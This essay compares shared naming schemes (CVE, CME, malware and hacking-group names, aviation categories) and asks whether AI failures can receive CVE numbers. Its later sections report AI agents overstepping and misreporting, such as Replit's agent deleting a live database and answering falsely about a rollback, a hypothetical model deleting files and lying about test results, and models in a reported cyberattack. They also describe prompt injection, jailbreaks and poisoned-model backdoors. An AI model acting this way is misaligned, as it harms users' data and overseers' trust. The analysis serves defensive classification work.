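Common numbering mostly helped buyers. Taylor (2001), in *A common language for security vulnerabilities*, told readers choosing between three scanners to ask how many CVE entries each covered. The article quotes Ranum, who by then called it "critical" for intrusion detection products to use a common language, and includes his company's product among those with CVE numbers. He does not explain why he changed his mind, but the change fits his 1999 condition that customers would have to want a common language.

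The US government was an important buyer. In September 2002 the standards agency NIST published *Use of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Vulnerability Naming Scheme* (Mell and Grance, 2002), which advised federal departments to give "substantial consideration" to CVE-compatible products and to use CVE numbers in their own reports. A department could then use a CVE number to tell a supplier that a vulnerability was still present after a patch, and both sides would know which one it meant. According to the CVE Program's *History*, in June 2004 the Defense Information Systems Agency required that certain security work be done with products that used CVE numbers.

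Government demand cannot explain the early growth, because the 81 products came before NIST published its guidance. From early on, though, federal agencies paid for CVE, and their senior executives sat on a council that promoted it.

### Giving out numbers before the announcement

Matching old records was slow. In the summer of 2000, ten organisations sent MITRE copies of their databases, which held about 8,400 entries in total. By the spring of 2002, MITRE had eliminated 2,500 as duplicates or as things that were not vulnerabilities. It needed more information about another 3,900 and had set 1,100 aside for further study. It had turned the remaining 900 into 563 candidates. Meanwhile, between 150 and 500 new reports arrived every month.

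Attaching a number was much easier before anyone published the flaw. A researcher or software company could ask MITRE to reserve one, share it with everyone involved, and print it in the first public announcement. Companies that wrote about the flaw afterwards could copy the number, so nobody had to read their reports to work out which ones described the same flaw.

MITRE then authorised other organisations to hand out numbers themselves. These first CNAs were large software companies and established third parties that passed reports between researchers and companies. MITRE gave each CNA a block of numbers, so it did not have to hear the details of a flaw while they were still secret. A software company could number only the flaws in its own products, and had to follow CVE's counting rules even where it would have counted differently. According to a 2003 message on the Information Security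 News mailing list, the arrangement also kept MITRE out of arguments over who was first, because if two researchers reported the same flaw to the company that made the software, the company would give them the same number.

There are now hundreds of CNAs, according to SC Media. They work under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026.

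Every CNA has a published scope, such as "Supplier X's products only". The CNA whose scope best fits a vulnerability, often the company that made the product, gets the first chance to number it, which the rules call a right of first refusal. If the vulnerability is already public and the CNA declines or fails to respond within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. If the Root agrees that there is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign a number within a further 72 hours.

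The arrangement leaves the decision to whoever knows the product best, but they may also want to keep the flaw quiet. The deadline gives some protection against a company that stays silent. Version 4.2.0 added a requirement that a CNA offer researchers a way to request a number without agreeing to terms that would restrict its publication. A CNA that doesn't do this loses its right to decide first.

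### What counts as one vulnerability

The rules define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality concerns who can read data, integrity who can alter it, and availability whether the system works when people need it. The definition also covers conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy, including an unwritten one. A fault with no effect on security should not get a number.

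Ordinary malicious code should not be included in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. MITRE considered including it in the early years because many users asked for standard virus names, and a virus on a computer technically met CVE's definition at the time. Martin and colleagues explain that including so many viruses would have made the list unusable for many people, and that MITRE thought the antivirus industry should name them.

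Once a CNA has determined that a vulnerability exists, it has to decide whether there is more than one. The main test is whether the flaws are independently fixable. Under an earlier version of the rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules*, two bugs are independently fixable if the developer could fix one without fixing the other, even if a single update in fact fixes both. Conditions that depend on each other count as one vulnerability.

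Suppose a researcher sends in four findings about a photo viewer and a related program. The result might look like this, using numbers that begin with CVE-1900, which the rules reserve for examples.

| Finding | Relevant fact | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer miscalculates the size of very large images | | CVE-1900-0001 |
| The viewer writes past the end of its memory when it opens such an image | This happens only after the miscalculation | CVE-1900-0001 |
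| The viewer opens locked albums without a password | The developer could repair this alone | CVE-1900-0002 |
| Another company's slideshow program makes the same miscalculation | It contains the same code | CVE-1900-0001 |

The four findings count as two vulnerabilities. If the second company had written its own code and made the same mistake, its program would get a third number.

A CNA often lacks some of these facts, and the rules set defaults for those cases. If it cannot tell whether two issues are independently fixable, it should assign one number. If it cannot tell whether two products share the faulty code, it should assign separate numbers. If it cannot decide whether an issue is a vulnerability, it should still assign a number, so that people can refer to the issue while they argue about it. These defaults make two CNAs with equally poor information more likely to reach the same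 answer.

By 2001, after a year and a half of revisions, MITRE had settled on rules that assigned numbers by type of flaw and affected versions. Two buffer overflows in the same version of one program got one number, even if they were in different parts of the code. Martin and colleagues admit that this was not ideal academically, but an analyst could apply the rules without seeing the code, and new information was less likely to change the result. The CVE Program's *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions* acknowledges that such rules did not always follow "natural" logic. In 2016, the program's *CVE Counting* proposed deciding by whether flaws could be fixed independently, instead of by type. Under the present test, those two buffer overflows would get two numbers if the developer could fix them separately.

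The software security company Semgrep complains in *The CVE program's new rules* that the definition of "independently fixable" is too vague for practical use. The complaint has some merit, because a developer can often choose between one broad repair and several narrow ones, and the 2026 rules still leave the interpretation to the CNA's judgement. Still, everyone applying the test considers the same question, and the product's developer can usually answer it.

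### Disagreements and corrections

Anyone may challenge the CVE Program's decision that a vulnerability exists, the number of identifiers assigned, or the content of a record. The parties should first try to settle the matter among themselves before using a formal procedure. A record can carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation, so people can keep using the number during the dispute. If two CNAs both claim a vulnerability, the lowest-ranking organisation that supervises both decides which one assigns the number. Disagreements about a CNA's scope can go up to the CVE Board, whose decision is final.

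A CNA may also merge or split vulnerabilities when it learns more. When it merges them, it must reject the redundant numbers and explain why, and it should consider which number people already use most. When it splits one, it must assign new numbers. MITRE realised early on that it should never simply erase a published entry, because companies' products might still contain the old number. Instead, it kept the entry, removed the description and pointed readers to the correct entry.

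New versions of the CVE rules do not apply to existing records. If they did, a change in the counting test could force companies to correct thousands of advisories, scanner databases and internal reports. As a result, the list contains vulnerabilities counted in different ways at different times, and a rise in the number of CVE entries from one year to the next may partly reflect a change in the rules.

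MITRE also learned that including even a little information in an identifier can cause trouble. At first a candidate's number began with CAN, and MITRE changed this to CVE when the board accepted the entry. Every company with a compatible product then had to update its database, and a customer who searched for the old form might find nothing. Martin and colleagues suggested recording the entry's status in a separate field. Numbers now have the CVE prefix from the start.

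### Why weaknesses have a separate list

Baker and colleagues, who helped design CVE, write that the lack of categories "drastically reduces the direct utility" of the list. They still considered the narrow scope a main reason for the project's steady progress, because it meant the board avoided many arguments.

The discussion on Firewall Wizards suggests what those arguments would have been like. Aylward replied to Doty that some users want to know which flaws affect the system they run, while others want to see similar flaws across many systems and understand why they occur. He joked that he had just invented a rival taxonomy, but both needs are real, and a list arranged for one would be awkward for the other.

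MITRE later created categories in the CWE list of weaknesses, which it based partly on entries in the CVE list. A CVE record must now give the type or cause of the vulnerability and should use CWE to do so. For example, CVE-2004-2761 and CVE-2020-5229 are both instances of CWE-328 and concern cryptographic methods that became insecure as computers grew more powerful. An administrator can use the CVE numbers to check whether a particular product still has its flaw, and a researcher can use the CWE number to help find other flaws of the same kind.

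One vulnerability can have several CWE categories, and a CNA can correct them without changing the CVE number. Since August 2026, a CNA that does not yet know a vulnerability's type or cause may publish the record without a category. It has to add the category once it has enough information, but by then people may have been using the number for weeks.

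## Which explanations of the difference survive comparison

CME and CVE were very similar naming schemes. MITRE ran both with US government funding, and both assigned plain numbers that companies could quote beside their own names. CVE has lasted since 1999, but CME stopped after issuing 39 numbers. An explanation of CVE's success is therefore incomplete if it applies equally well to CME.

The usual explanations concern the kind of label, who runs the scheme, how many things need labels, what those things are, when they are labelled, and what companies and their customers want. A single case can weaken an explanation if a scheme had the supposed cause of success but still failed, which means the cause was not enough, or if a scheme succeeded without it, which means the cause was not necessary.

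### Numbers and a neutral operator

If companies can't share a label because specialists dispute whether a descriptive name is accurate, they should be able to share a plain number, since it doesn't describe the failure.

The CARO scheme fits this argument because its names depended on judgements about families. CME does not fit, because organisations could quote CME-24 without deciding which family the worm belonged to, and many still left the number out.

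Numbering alone doesn't explain why CVE spread and CME didn't, since CVE-1999-0067 is no easier to remember than CME-24. Some critics did blame the numbers. Bontchev argued that people misremember them, and that two closely related variants could have very different ones. In The Register's *Virus names likely a lost cause* (2006), Vincent Weafer of Symantec recalls a proposal to take names from a list, as meteorologists do for hurricanes. He thought users would find "Alice" harder to understand than "KamaSutra". These drawbacks are real, and they probably hurt CME more than CVE because CME's main audience was the general public.

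A neutral, publicly funded operator is not enough to get companies to use a shared naming scheme, although it may still be necessary. Companies may refuse to use a label that a competitor controls, and they lose that reason to refuse if the operator sells no competing product. But CME had this advantage too, because MITRE, which ran it, sold no antivirus products.

CME's neutrality had limits. Companies could join only by invitation, and eWeek's *Malware Naming Plan Gets Chilly Reception* (2005) reports that people at a Dublin conference objected to CME's dependence on the major antivirus companies. But CVE's board also included many companies with products to sell, so this probably explains little of the difference.

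### The volume of malware

A shared scheme will break down if people have to examine every item before labelling it and new items arrive faster than people can examine them. The CARO committee stopped choosing names for this reason.

Volume did not overwhelm CME's operator, which assigned only about one number a month. CME's members had expected this problem and limited what they sent in. In October 2005 one of them, Nick FitzGerald, told the Dublin audience that they could not submit 20 or 30 samples a month. CME had assigned 23 numbers by then, and it assigned only 16 more. In November 2006 MITRE extended the scheme from outbreaks to the most common malware, but it expected only a handful of submissions.

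CVE coped with far more entries, over 63,000 by the time the CVE Program prepared for possibly needing more than 9,999 new numbers in 2014. Malware arrived in even larger numbers. In 2008 a Kaspersky researcher told Seltzer that the company received tens of thousands of unique samples a day, though many were presumably versions of the same programs.

A scheme can also succeed without covering everything. Bontchev told the Dublin conference that 73% of vulnerabilities had no CVE number when he last checked. He meant this as a warning about CME, but if he was right, CVE had become the industry's usual reference while covering only about a quarter of vulnerabilities. CME covered much less, fewer than one in 2,500 of the malicious programs that appeared while it operated.

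The number of threats probably hurt CME indirectly. The members could not number them all, so they first had to decide which were serious enough, and Seltzer pointed out that this could take hours. That delay gave rival names time to spread. Customers who looked up an ordinary virus would almost never find a CME number, so they had little reason to make a habit of using one.

### An owner and a repair

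People can share a label if they can check whether they mean the same thing by it. Two flaws count as separate vulnerabilities if each can be repaired without the other, and whoever maintains the product can usually tell whether that is so. Deciding which malware belongs to the same family takes more judgement, so competent analysts can disagree.

This explains the trouble with family names, but CME did not number families. MITRE's *About CME* defines a threat as a single entity that includes all the files involved in one incident. The Nimda worm, for instance, spread through email, a flaw in web servers and other routes, and all its forms had one number. The members also exchanged samples so they could examine the same evidence, though they did not always agree about it. A McAfee researcher on CME's board acknowledged in Dublin that antivirus products identify threats differently, so one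 attack might get two numbers or two attacks might share one. But the members told apart the two Graweg programs, which the companies' own names had confused.

Malware's lack of an owner was probably a bigger problem. Seltzer observed in 2005 that the company behind a vulnerable product often worked with MITRE to get the CVE number. A new worm has no equivalent company, because its author will not apply for a number and no antivirus company that receives a copy has a better claim than the others to name it. CVE could therefore let software companies number the flaws in their own products, but CME had no obvious way to divide malware among its members.

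A naming scheme can start without owners, as CVE did when MITRE compiled the first entries itself from existing databases. Owners become important when there are more new entries than the operator can handle alone.

### When the number arrives

According to the argument from timing, people repeat the first label they see. A CVE number can appear in the first announcement of a vulnerability, but malware is already infecting computers when antivirus companies discover it, so they have to name it before they can agree on a number.

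CME-24 supports the argument, because it was among CME's most widely used numbers and it arrived before the worm did its damage. However, CVE also succeeded with flaws that already had names, such as the phf flaw. Companies' scanners and databases still covered that flaw, so companies could use a number that arrived late.

A number therefore does not have to come first, as long as people still need it when it comes. In most outbreaks, people needed it most in the first day or two. If many people had wanted CME numbers as a lasting reference, as Weafer expected, CME could have survived despite being slow to assign them in each outbreak.

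### What companies and customers wanted

Antivirus companies gained publicity from the names they gave viruses and had reason to fear easy comparisons between their products. According to The Register, companies seemed less likely to cooperate on naming as a virus attracted more attention. The worm MSBlast, for example, was also called Blaster, Lovesan and Poza.

Companies that sold vulnerability scanners had commercial interests similar to those of antivirus companies. Yet Internet Security Systems, which had its own database to protect, added CVE numbers to its scanner. CME asked no more of antivirus companies. Commercial interest can explain why companies keep their own names, but not why they would add a shared number to one kind of product and neglect it in another.

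Customer demand may explain the difference. Adding CVE numbers to a product takes work, and a company has more reason to do it if customers prefer products that have them. The numbers helped people choose between vulnerability scanners, and this demand did not depend on the government. When Mell and Grance advised US agencies to use CVE, they wrote that the security industry had already widely accepted it.

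There was some demand for CME too. A Wells Fargo employee welcomed it in Dublin, and an antivirus specialist at the email security company MessageLabs told The Register that customers had found the common number helpful. But MITRE was still urging users to ask their suppliers for CME numbers. The IT head for Norfolk, Virginia, told Roberts that he did not care what companies called viruses "as long as they kill those suckers", but he thought the numbers would help him answer users' questions.

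His remark suggests why demand was weaker. An administrator who learns of a vulnerability has to find the patch, work out which computers need it and check that it worked, often with tools from several companies. An antivirus product usually removes a virus without anyone having to look it up.

### Names for hacking groups

Security companies also name the groups that carry out attacks. They often track a group for years, so they have much more time to agree on a name than they had during a virus outbreak. Even so, Microsoft calls one group Midnight Blizzard, while CrowdStrike, another large security company, calls it Cozy Bear and others call it APT29 or UNC2452.

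*Hesperus is Phosphorus* (2025) describes a program that collects names for hacking groups and clusters those that appear to refer to the same group. It sorted 3,287 names into 977 clusters, of which only 2% had 15 or more names. Groups tended to have more names when more companies reported on them and when there were more public reports about them. This could mean that companies want their own names for famous groups, or just that each additional company adds a name. The researchers could not verify some of the supposed matches.

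In June 2025 Microsoft and CrowdStrike published a crosswalk between their names for threat actors. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* stresses that the companies were not trying to create a single standard, which CrowdStrike considered impractical and perhaps impossible. Analysts at the two companies had matched more than 80 groups by comparing what they knew. According to CrowdStrike, earlier crosswalks had mostly relied on outside researchers who judged from published reports whether two companies meant the same group.

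Google and Palo Alto Networks had agreed to contribute to the crosswalk, and a year later Google introduced another set of names. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) replaces numbered names such as APT29 with two-word names, in which the second word usually indicates the country. APT29 became Ice Relic, where "Relic" indicates Russia. Google's reason was that numbers give defenders too little information and have to be memorised. It kept the old names searchable and preserved its links to other companies' names, so the crosswalk needs more entries but still works.

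People disagree about why a common scheme has not emerged. Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* argues that the industry lacks the will to adopt one, because memorable names advertise the companies that coin them. It proposes that governments encourage common names through public contracts and insurance. Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report* (2025) accepts that branding is one reason, but adds that companies base names on their own observations, which may differ. Google says that no two organisations see exactly the same activity.

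One company might find an intruder's emails at several banks while another finds an intruder's server during an attack on a ministry. They may have found one group, or two groups that rent the same server. The companies cannot settle this by comparing names, and they may not be free to show each other their customers' data.

Just Security's examples make the companies' explanation more convincing. It cites NATO's common names for foreign aircraft and the international codes for diseases, but an aircraft is a physical object that several countries can observe, and a disease code is a category. A common naming scheme would not have shown whether the group Scattered Spider was behind a series of attacks on British shops, which Just Security notes nobody yet knew.

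Google's history also suggests that competition is only part of the problem, since putting two teams under one owner did not quickly produce common names. According to CyberScoop's *Google’s solution to hacker name confusion*, Google bought the security company Mandiant in 2022, and Mandiant and Google's own analysts had overlapping names for the same hacker groups. Google announced its unified naming system only in July 2026.

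### Aviation's occurrence categories

Aviation did agree on shared labels, although these are categories rather than identifiers. In 1999, the year CVE opened, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) set up a joint team to write them. ICAO is the United Nations agency for civil aviation, and CAST brings together US officials and industry leaders.

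CAST/ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) lists 36 categories for accidents and incidents, including "other" and "unknown". Each has a short code, a definition and notes on borderline cases. For example, "controlled flight into terrain" covers a collision or near collision with the ground during flight, with no sign that the crew had lost control. If the crew had lost control, the category is "loss of control".

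Investigators can assign several categories to one accident. If an engine fails, the crew loses control and a fire after the crash makes the outcome worse, they record all three. They don't have to agree on which event was the real cause before they classify the accident. Malware analysts had a harder task under the CARO scheme, because they had to put each program in one family even if its author had copied code from several.

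The team had other advantages. An international convention already defined "accident" and "incident", so the team did not have to decide what to classify. Its members came from airlines, manufacturers, pilots' associations, regulators and accident investigators, the kinds of organisations that would use the categories. They also shared a purpose. *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* traces CAST to a 1997 campaign to cut the US airline fatality rate by 80% within ten years. CAST reported a fall of 83%, but this does not show how much the shared categories contributed.

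The joint team offered the categories as a target for new systems and did not expect organisations to change their existing databases immediately. It also kept revising the categories. Collisions with birds went under "other" until 2008, when the team gave them their own category and invited organisations to update their old records.

A separate group checks how people apply the categories. ICAO's *Updates on Annex 13 and Doc 9756 Amendments* (2021) lists the group's members as about 17 national and regional authorities, eight international organisations, eight manufacturers and 11 ICAO representatives. Each year they review the classification of the previous year's accidents involving aeroplanes heavier than 5,700 kilograms. ICAO's reporting form also has fields for the date, country and aircraft registration, which are usually enough to show whether two reports concern the same accident.

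The agreement has gaps. According to ICAO's paper, countries in the Asia-Pacific region very rarely reported incidents directly, so the review group relied mostly on manufacturers, international organisations and the media. Countries also had trouble separating serious incidents from ordinary ones, so ICAO added a flow chart to help. Another regional monitoring programme kept its own categories, which ICAO had to map to the shared ones.

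### The cases side by side

| Condition | CARO names | CME | CVE | Hacking groups | Aviation categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is a plain number | No | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| A neutral body runs the scheme | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The scheme can handle the volume | Only at first | By leaving most malware out | Mostly, by sharing the work | Probably | Yes |
| Organisations can check whether they mean the same thing | Often not, for families | Usually | Usually | Often not | Usually |
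| Somebody has an accepted right to decide | Only at first | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The label arrives while people need it | Sometimes | Rarely | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Organisations can keep their own labels | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Users want a common label | Yes, with little influence | Some do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | A common format but different names | Closed after 39 numbers | General use | Crosswalks | General use, with gaps |

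Some of the table's entries are debatable, but they make it hard to defend any explanation that relies on one condition. Companies that track hacking groups have time and interested customers, but they often cannot check whether they mean the same group. CME's members could usually check whether they had the same malware, but the numbers came late, nobody had a special right to assign them, and few customers insisted on them. CVE and aviation met all these conditions.

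### Objections to the comparison

Five cases cannot establish what caused two successes, especially with eight conditions to consider. CVE and aviation also share features that the table leaves out, such as large government agencies that depend on the results. The comparison is better at ruling out explanations. CME had numbers and a neutral operator but still failed, so those two conditions do not guarantee success. Comparing CME with CVE helps here because they had the same operator and much of the same design.

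CVE's advantages may also seem obvious only because CVE succeeded. What people wrote beforehand offers some protection against this hindsight. Seltzer predicted CME's difficulties in September 2005, before its public launch, but he gave several reasons, and CME's failure does not show which of them was right. Marcus Ranum's early reluctance about CVE shows that its success was not obvious at first.

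CVE is a success here only in the sense that competing organisations routinely use the same number for the same flaw and have a way to correct mistakes. It still has duplicates, disputes and missing entries. CME's list may well have been cleaner, but it failed because too few people needed it.

### Conditions that could apply to AI

Plain numbers and a neutral operator are still sensible choices for an AI incident scheme because they avoid some disputes. The comparison suggests the scheme would also need the following.

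1. Organisations with separate reports can tell whether they describe the same event, using facts available to all of them. Aviation has the aircraft's registration and the date. An AI scheme would need something comparable.
2. Some organisation has an accepted right to assign the identifier, and another can do so if the first refuses or stays silent.
3. The identifier is available while people are still investigating, comparing or counting the incident. It doesn't have to appear in the first report.
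4. Enough people need to combine reports from different organisations, and they can persuade or require those organisations to include the identifier.
5. Each organisation can add the identifier to its records without giving up its own titles, categories or definition of an incident.

Organisations that also want to share categories have to agree on more. Aviation's experience suggests allowing several categories per incident, writing rules for borderline cases, and having a group of specialists review the results. The aviation team also began with an agreed definition of an accident, whereas organisations that record AI incidents still disagree about whether to include near misses.

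## Which AI failures can already receive a vulnerability number

AI products are software, and CVE already meets these conditions for software flaws, so some AI failures can get a shared identifier today without a new scheme. Under the CVE Program's rules, a CNA may not decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on a product's use of AI. It must apply the usual definition of a vulnerability, which covers exploitable weaknesses in a product and conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy.

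| Failure | Example | Can it get a CVE number? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary bug in an AI product | A connection flaw in a coding agent | Yes |
| An attack through the model's input | Planted text makes an office assistant leak data | Usually, if a particular product is at fault |
| Misbehaviour with no attacker | Replit's agent deletes a live database | Usually not |

### Bugs in AI products

*The AI Factor*, a report by the security company Black Kite, lists CVE-2025-52882, a flaw in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The flaw let an attacker get from a developer's web browser into the code editor and run commands there. The same flaw in an editor without AI would also have qualified for a vulnerability number.

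Model files can also pose a security risk, because some formats allow them to carry program code that runs when someone loads the file. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that the vulnerability number should go to the software that loads the file, because people can remove the risk by switching to a safer format.

### Attacks through the model's input

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that a language model will read. The model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest of the text. Suppose an assistant summarises a user's email. A stranger could send the user a message that instructs the assistant to forward the user's other messages. If the assistant complies, the stranger gets private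 data without a password.

Using planted text to extract data from an AI product fits CVE's definition of a vulnerability, since there is an attacker, a loss of confidentiality and a product at fault. One example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Black Kite, an attacker could use planted text to extract data without the user clicking on anything.

Jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, have a weaker claim to a vulnerability number. Under the CVE rules, a way around an inherently imperfect detection technique should not count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Most chatbot safety filters are inherently imperfect, so a phrase that gets past one would probably not qualify.

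### The CWE entry for prompt injection

Prompt injection also has a category in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that means the model cannot distinguish users' input from the developer's instructions. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and CWE's AI working group helped revise it.

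The category is narrower than the everyday meaning of "prompt injection". According to its guidance, a different category may fit better if the problem is jailbreaking, or if the product built its prompt from a third-party source that should not have been trusted. The stranger's email is arguably such a source, so two CNAs could reasonably put that attack in different categories.

By early December 2026, 32 CVE records cited CWE-1427. In one, users of REMS, a monitoring product, could get its chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. In another, from Amazon, planted content could run commands in a subscriber's workspace on the company's coding service, Kiro Web. The attack worked only with certain models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, but Amazon listed Kiro Web as the affected product and fixed the problem there.

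A third record, which IBM published on 3 December, is probably in the wrong category. It describes a flaw in the IBM i operating system that lets users run their own code with administrator privileges, and nothing in the description involves a language model. IBM can still correct the category, but until it does, a count of prompt injection flaws based on the 32 records will include at least one that doesn't belong. The count may also miss flaws that CNAs filed under other categories.

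### Misbehaviour without an attacker

Most of the harmful agent incidents that Wang and colleagues collected had no attacker, and such failures usually fall outside CVE. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, a CNA for software related to the Erlang programming language, publishes four conditions that an issue must meet to receive a number: it is in a released product, an attacker can trigger it, it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it violates the product's intended security model. The Replit deletion fails the second condition because nobody attacked the agent.

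CVE's own definition is broader. The part about security policies does not mention an attacker, and the rules give "a decrease in availability of a target" as an example of a security impact. The deletion made the data unavailable for a time. But it is hard to find a policy that the agent violated. It used access that the platform had given it, and Lemkin's code freeze was an instruction in a conversation. If every ignored instruction violated a security policy, any chatbot that disobeyed its user would have a vulnerability.

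There is a stronger case for giving a vulnerability number to Replit's design than to its agent's behaviour. CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it leads to surprising security behaviour, and this arguably applies to a default that let development work reach live data. The number would then identify the setting but would not cover the agent's false answer about the rollback.

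The same division applies when a model is the attacker. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, reports that a cyberattack by OpenAI's models involved at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNAs could assign CVE numbers to those vulnerabilities if they were in publicly available products. No CVE number would identify the models' use of them, which most safety researchers would want to track.

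### The CVE AI working group

The CVE Program has a working group on these questions, formed in August 2024 according to the security company Zafran. That December, a member of the CVE Board called for guidelines on AI to be defined urgently because outside organisations might otherwise shape what CVE covered (CVE Program, 2024).

The working group asked its members which cases they would give a number. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) describes the results as "surprisingly mixed". The group was also still trying to clarify basic terms, including the difference between a model and a system. If specialists inside the program disagreed, hundreds of separate CNAs were unlikely to agree without guidance.

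By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) reports that the playbook covered prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files, among other issues. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications that use AI models, not in the models themselves. The board had not yet decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

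NVIDIA gives a fuller argument for the same view. It compares a model to a database that runs whatever query it receives. If a website passes a stranger's query straight to the database, the fault is in the website. Before a flaw in a model gets a number, NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a number would help people find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answers are almost always no, because any model that strangers can query freely is open to the same kinds of attack.

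NVIDIA allows one exception. If an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, the resulting model may contain a hidden trigger that other models lack, and a vulnerability number could help people avoid that file. This exception slightly weakens the general argument, because a model that no one has tampered with can also have a harmful tendency that its predecessor lacked. Users would want to know which release to avoid for the same reason.

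A final playbook does not seem to have appeared, and the revision history of the August 2026 rules lists no change specific to AI products. The program's recent work on AI has mostly concerned a different problem, the number of vulnerabilities that AI systems find in other software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's count of 1,596 vulnerabilities disclosed by 22 May 2026.

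More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a CVE forum on the subject on 30 July. According to notes from the CVE Program (2026), participants complained of duplicates, false positives and polished reports of flaws that did not exist. Some said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before.

The program has also announced a six-month pilot that lets selected AI companies number the vulnerabilities their models find. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires them to supply reproducible evidence and have people validate the findings. If the company that makes the vulnerable product is a CNA, the AI company must let it assign the number. Otherwise, the AI company can assign one after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so. The terms do not provide for numbering a model's own misbehaviour.

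### How many CVE records concern AI

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, analysed about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Several AI agents sorted each record into one of three categories, with some proposing a classification and others criticising it.

| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Non-AI | 98.43% | 126,000 |
| AI supply chain: traditional flaws in the software that AI systems depend on | 1.05% | 1,340 |
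| Adversarial AI: attacks on the AI itself | 0.52% | 670 |

About two thirds of the AI-related records concerned traditional flaws. Records in the adversarial category became more common from 2024. The system also sorted the adversarial records by attack type, using a NIST taxonomy, and some types had few records. Maugeri concludes that researchers should study those types more and that CVE records should contain more detail.

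None of the three categories covers failures without an attacker, so the study cannot show whether any such failures have received numbers. Its total also depends on what counts as AI-related. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 6,086 AI-related CVEs, about three times the study's total, and 363 of them concern AI agents. Expel, another security company, tracks more than 1,250 from 50 AI vendors. The three sources could use the same CVE numbers and still reach different totals, because CVE has no agreed category for AI.

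### Databases and reports for AI flaws

Some researchers have built separate schemes for flaws that CVE leaves out. The best-known is the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) explains that AVID numbers each entry and distinguishes vulnerabilities from reports, which describe concrete cases. Several reports can belong to one vulnerability. AVID's taxonomy covers ethics and performance as well as security, and a second set of categories records the stage of development at which a problem arises.

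AVID can therefore number problems that involve no attack. AVID-2025-R0002 concerns a model that rates text as positive or negative. The model gave biased ratings to the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" for some countries. A CVE CNA would almost certainly reject that report, because the bias does not affect security.

AVID has barely grown, which suggests that few people use it. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, counted 48 entries in June 2024. In their 2026 review, Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities, none newer than 2023, and 10 reports on its website, a total of 50. By comparison, Bieringer and colleagues list over 1,000 entries for Huntr, which collects ordinary security flaws and links them to CVE numbers.

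Bieringer and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Cattell and Ghosh for a process like CVE's that would also judge reports of unwanted behaviour unrelated to security. Their own proposal is a form for reporting AI security incidents, which includes the exact version of the model, its intended use and the sources of its data and code. They consulted twelve industry experts, but presented the form as a draft for discussion. They also point out that flaws can be hard to report because they may depend on details of the model that its owner regards as trade secrets.

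Many companies are not set up to receive reports of AI vulnerabilities. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. It also found that the policies concentrate on technical flaws, whereas most real AI incidents involve harmful content.

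### Could CVE cover misalignment?

The main argument for widening CVE is that it already has numbers, rules and a dispute procedure. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues for adding AI vulnerability standards to trusted systems such as CVE, although it does not mention misalignment. CVE's rules also allow for expansion. Under them, CNAs should already assign numbers to doubtful cases, and the program must consider updating the rules if people come to agree about such "vulnerability-like" issues.

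AI companies are also becoming CNAs. Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026 (Callahan, 2026, *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*). Other CNAs should normally accept a company's judgement that its own product has a vulnerability. An AI company whose scope included its own models could therefore try assigning CVE numbers to a few serious cases of misbehaviour, without waiting for the whole CVE program to agree.

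CVE does not require a fix, so the lack of a patch for misalignment does not by itself prevent it from receiving a number. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) describes a workshop at which participants discussed how this lack complicates the usual practice of keeping a flaw secret until a fix is ready. A CVE record also does not need a conventional version number, since Amazon's record for Kiro Web identifies the affected versions by date.

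The counting rules pose a harder problem, because a CNA that cannot tell whether two flaws are independently fixable should give them a single number. Suppose a model sometimes deletes files without permission and sometimes lies about its test results. Both behaviours may come from the same training, and often nobody would know in advance whether retraining the model to stop one would also stop the other. The default rule could therefore put much of the model's misbehaviour under one number, which would give readers little more information than the model's name.

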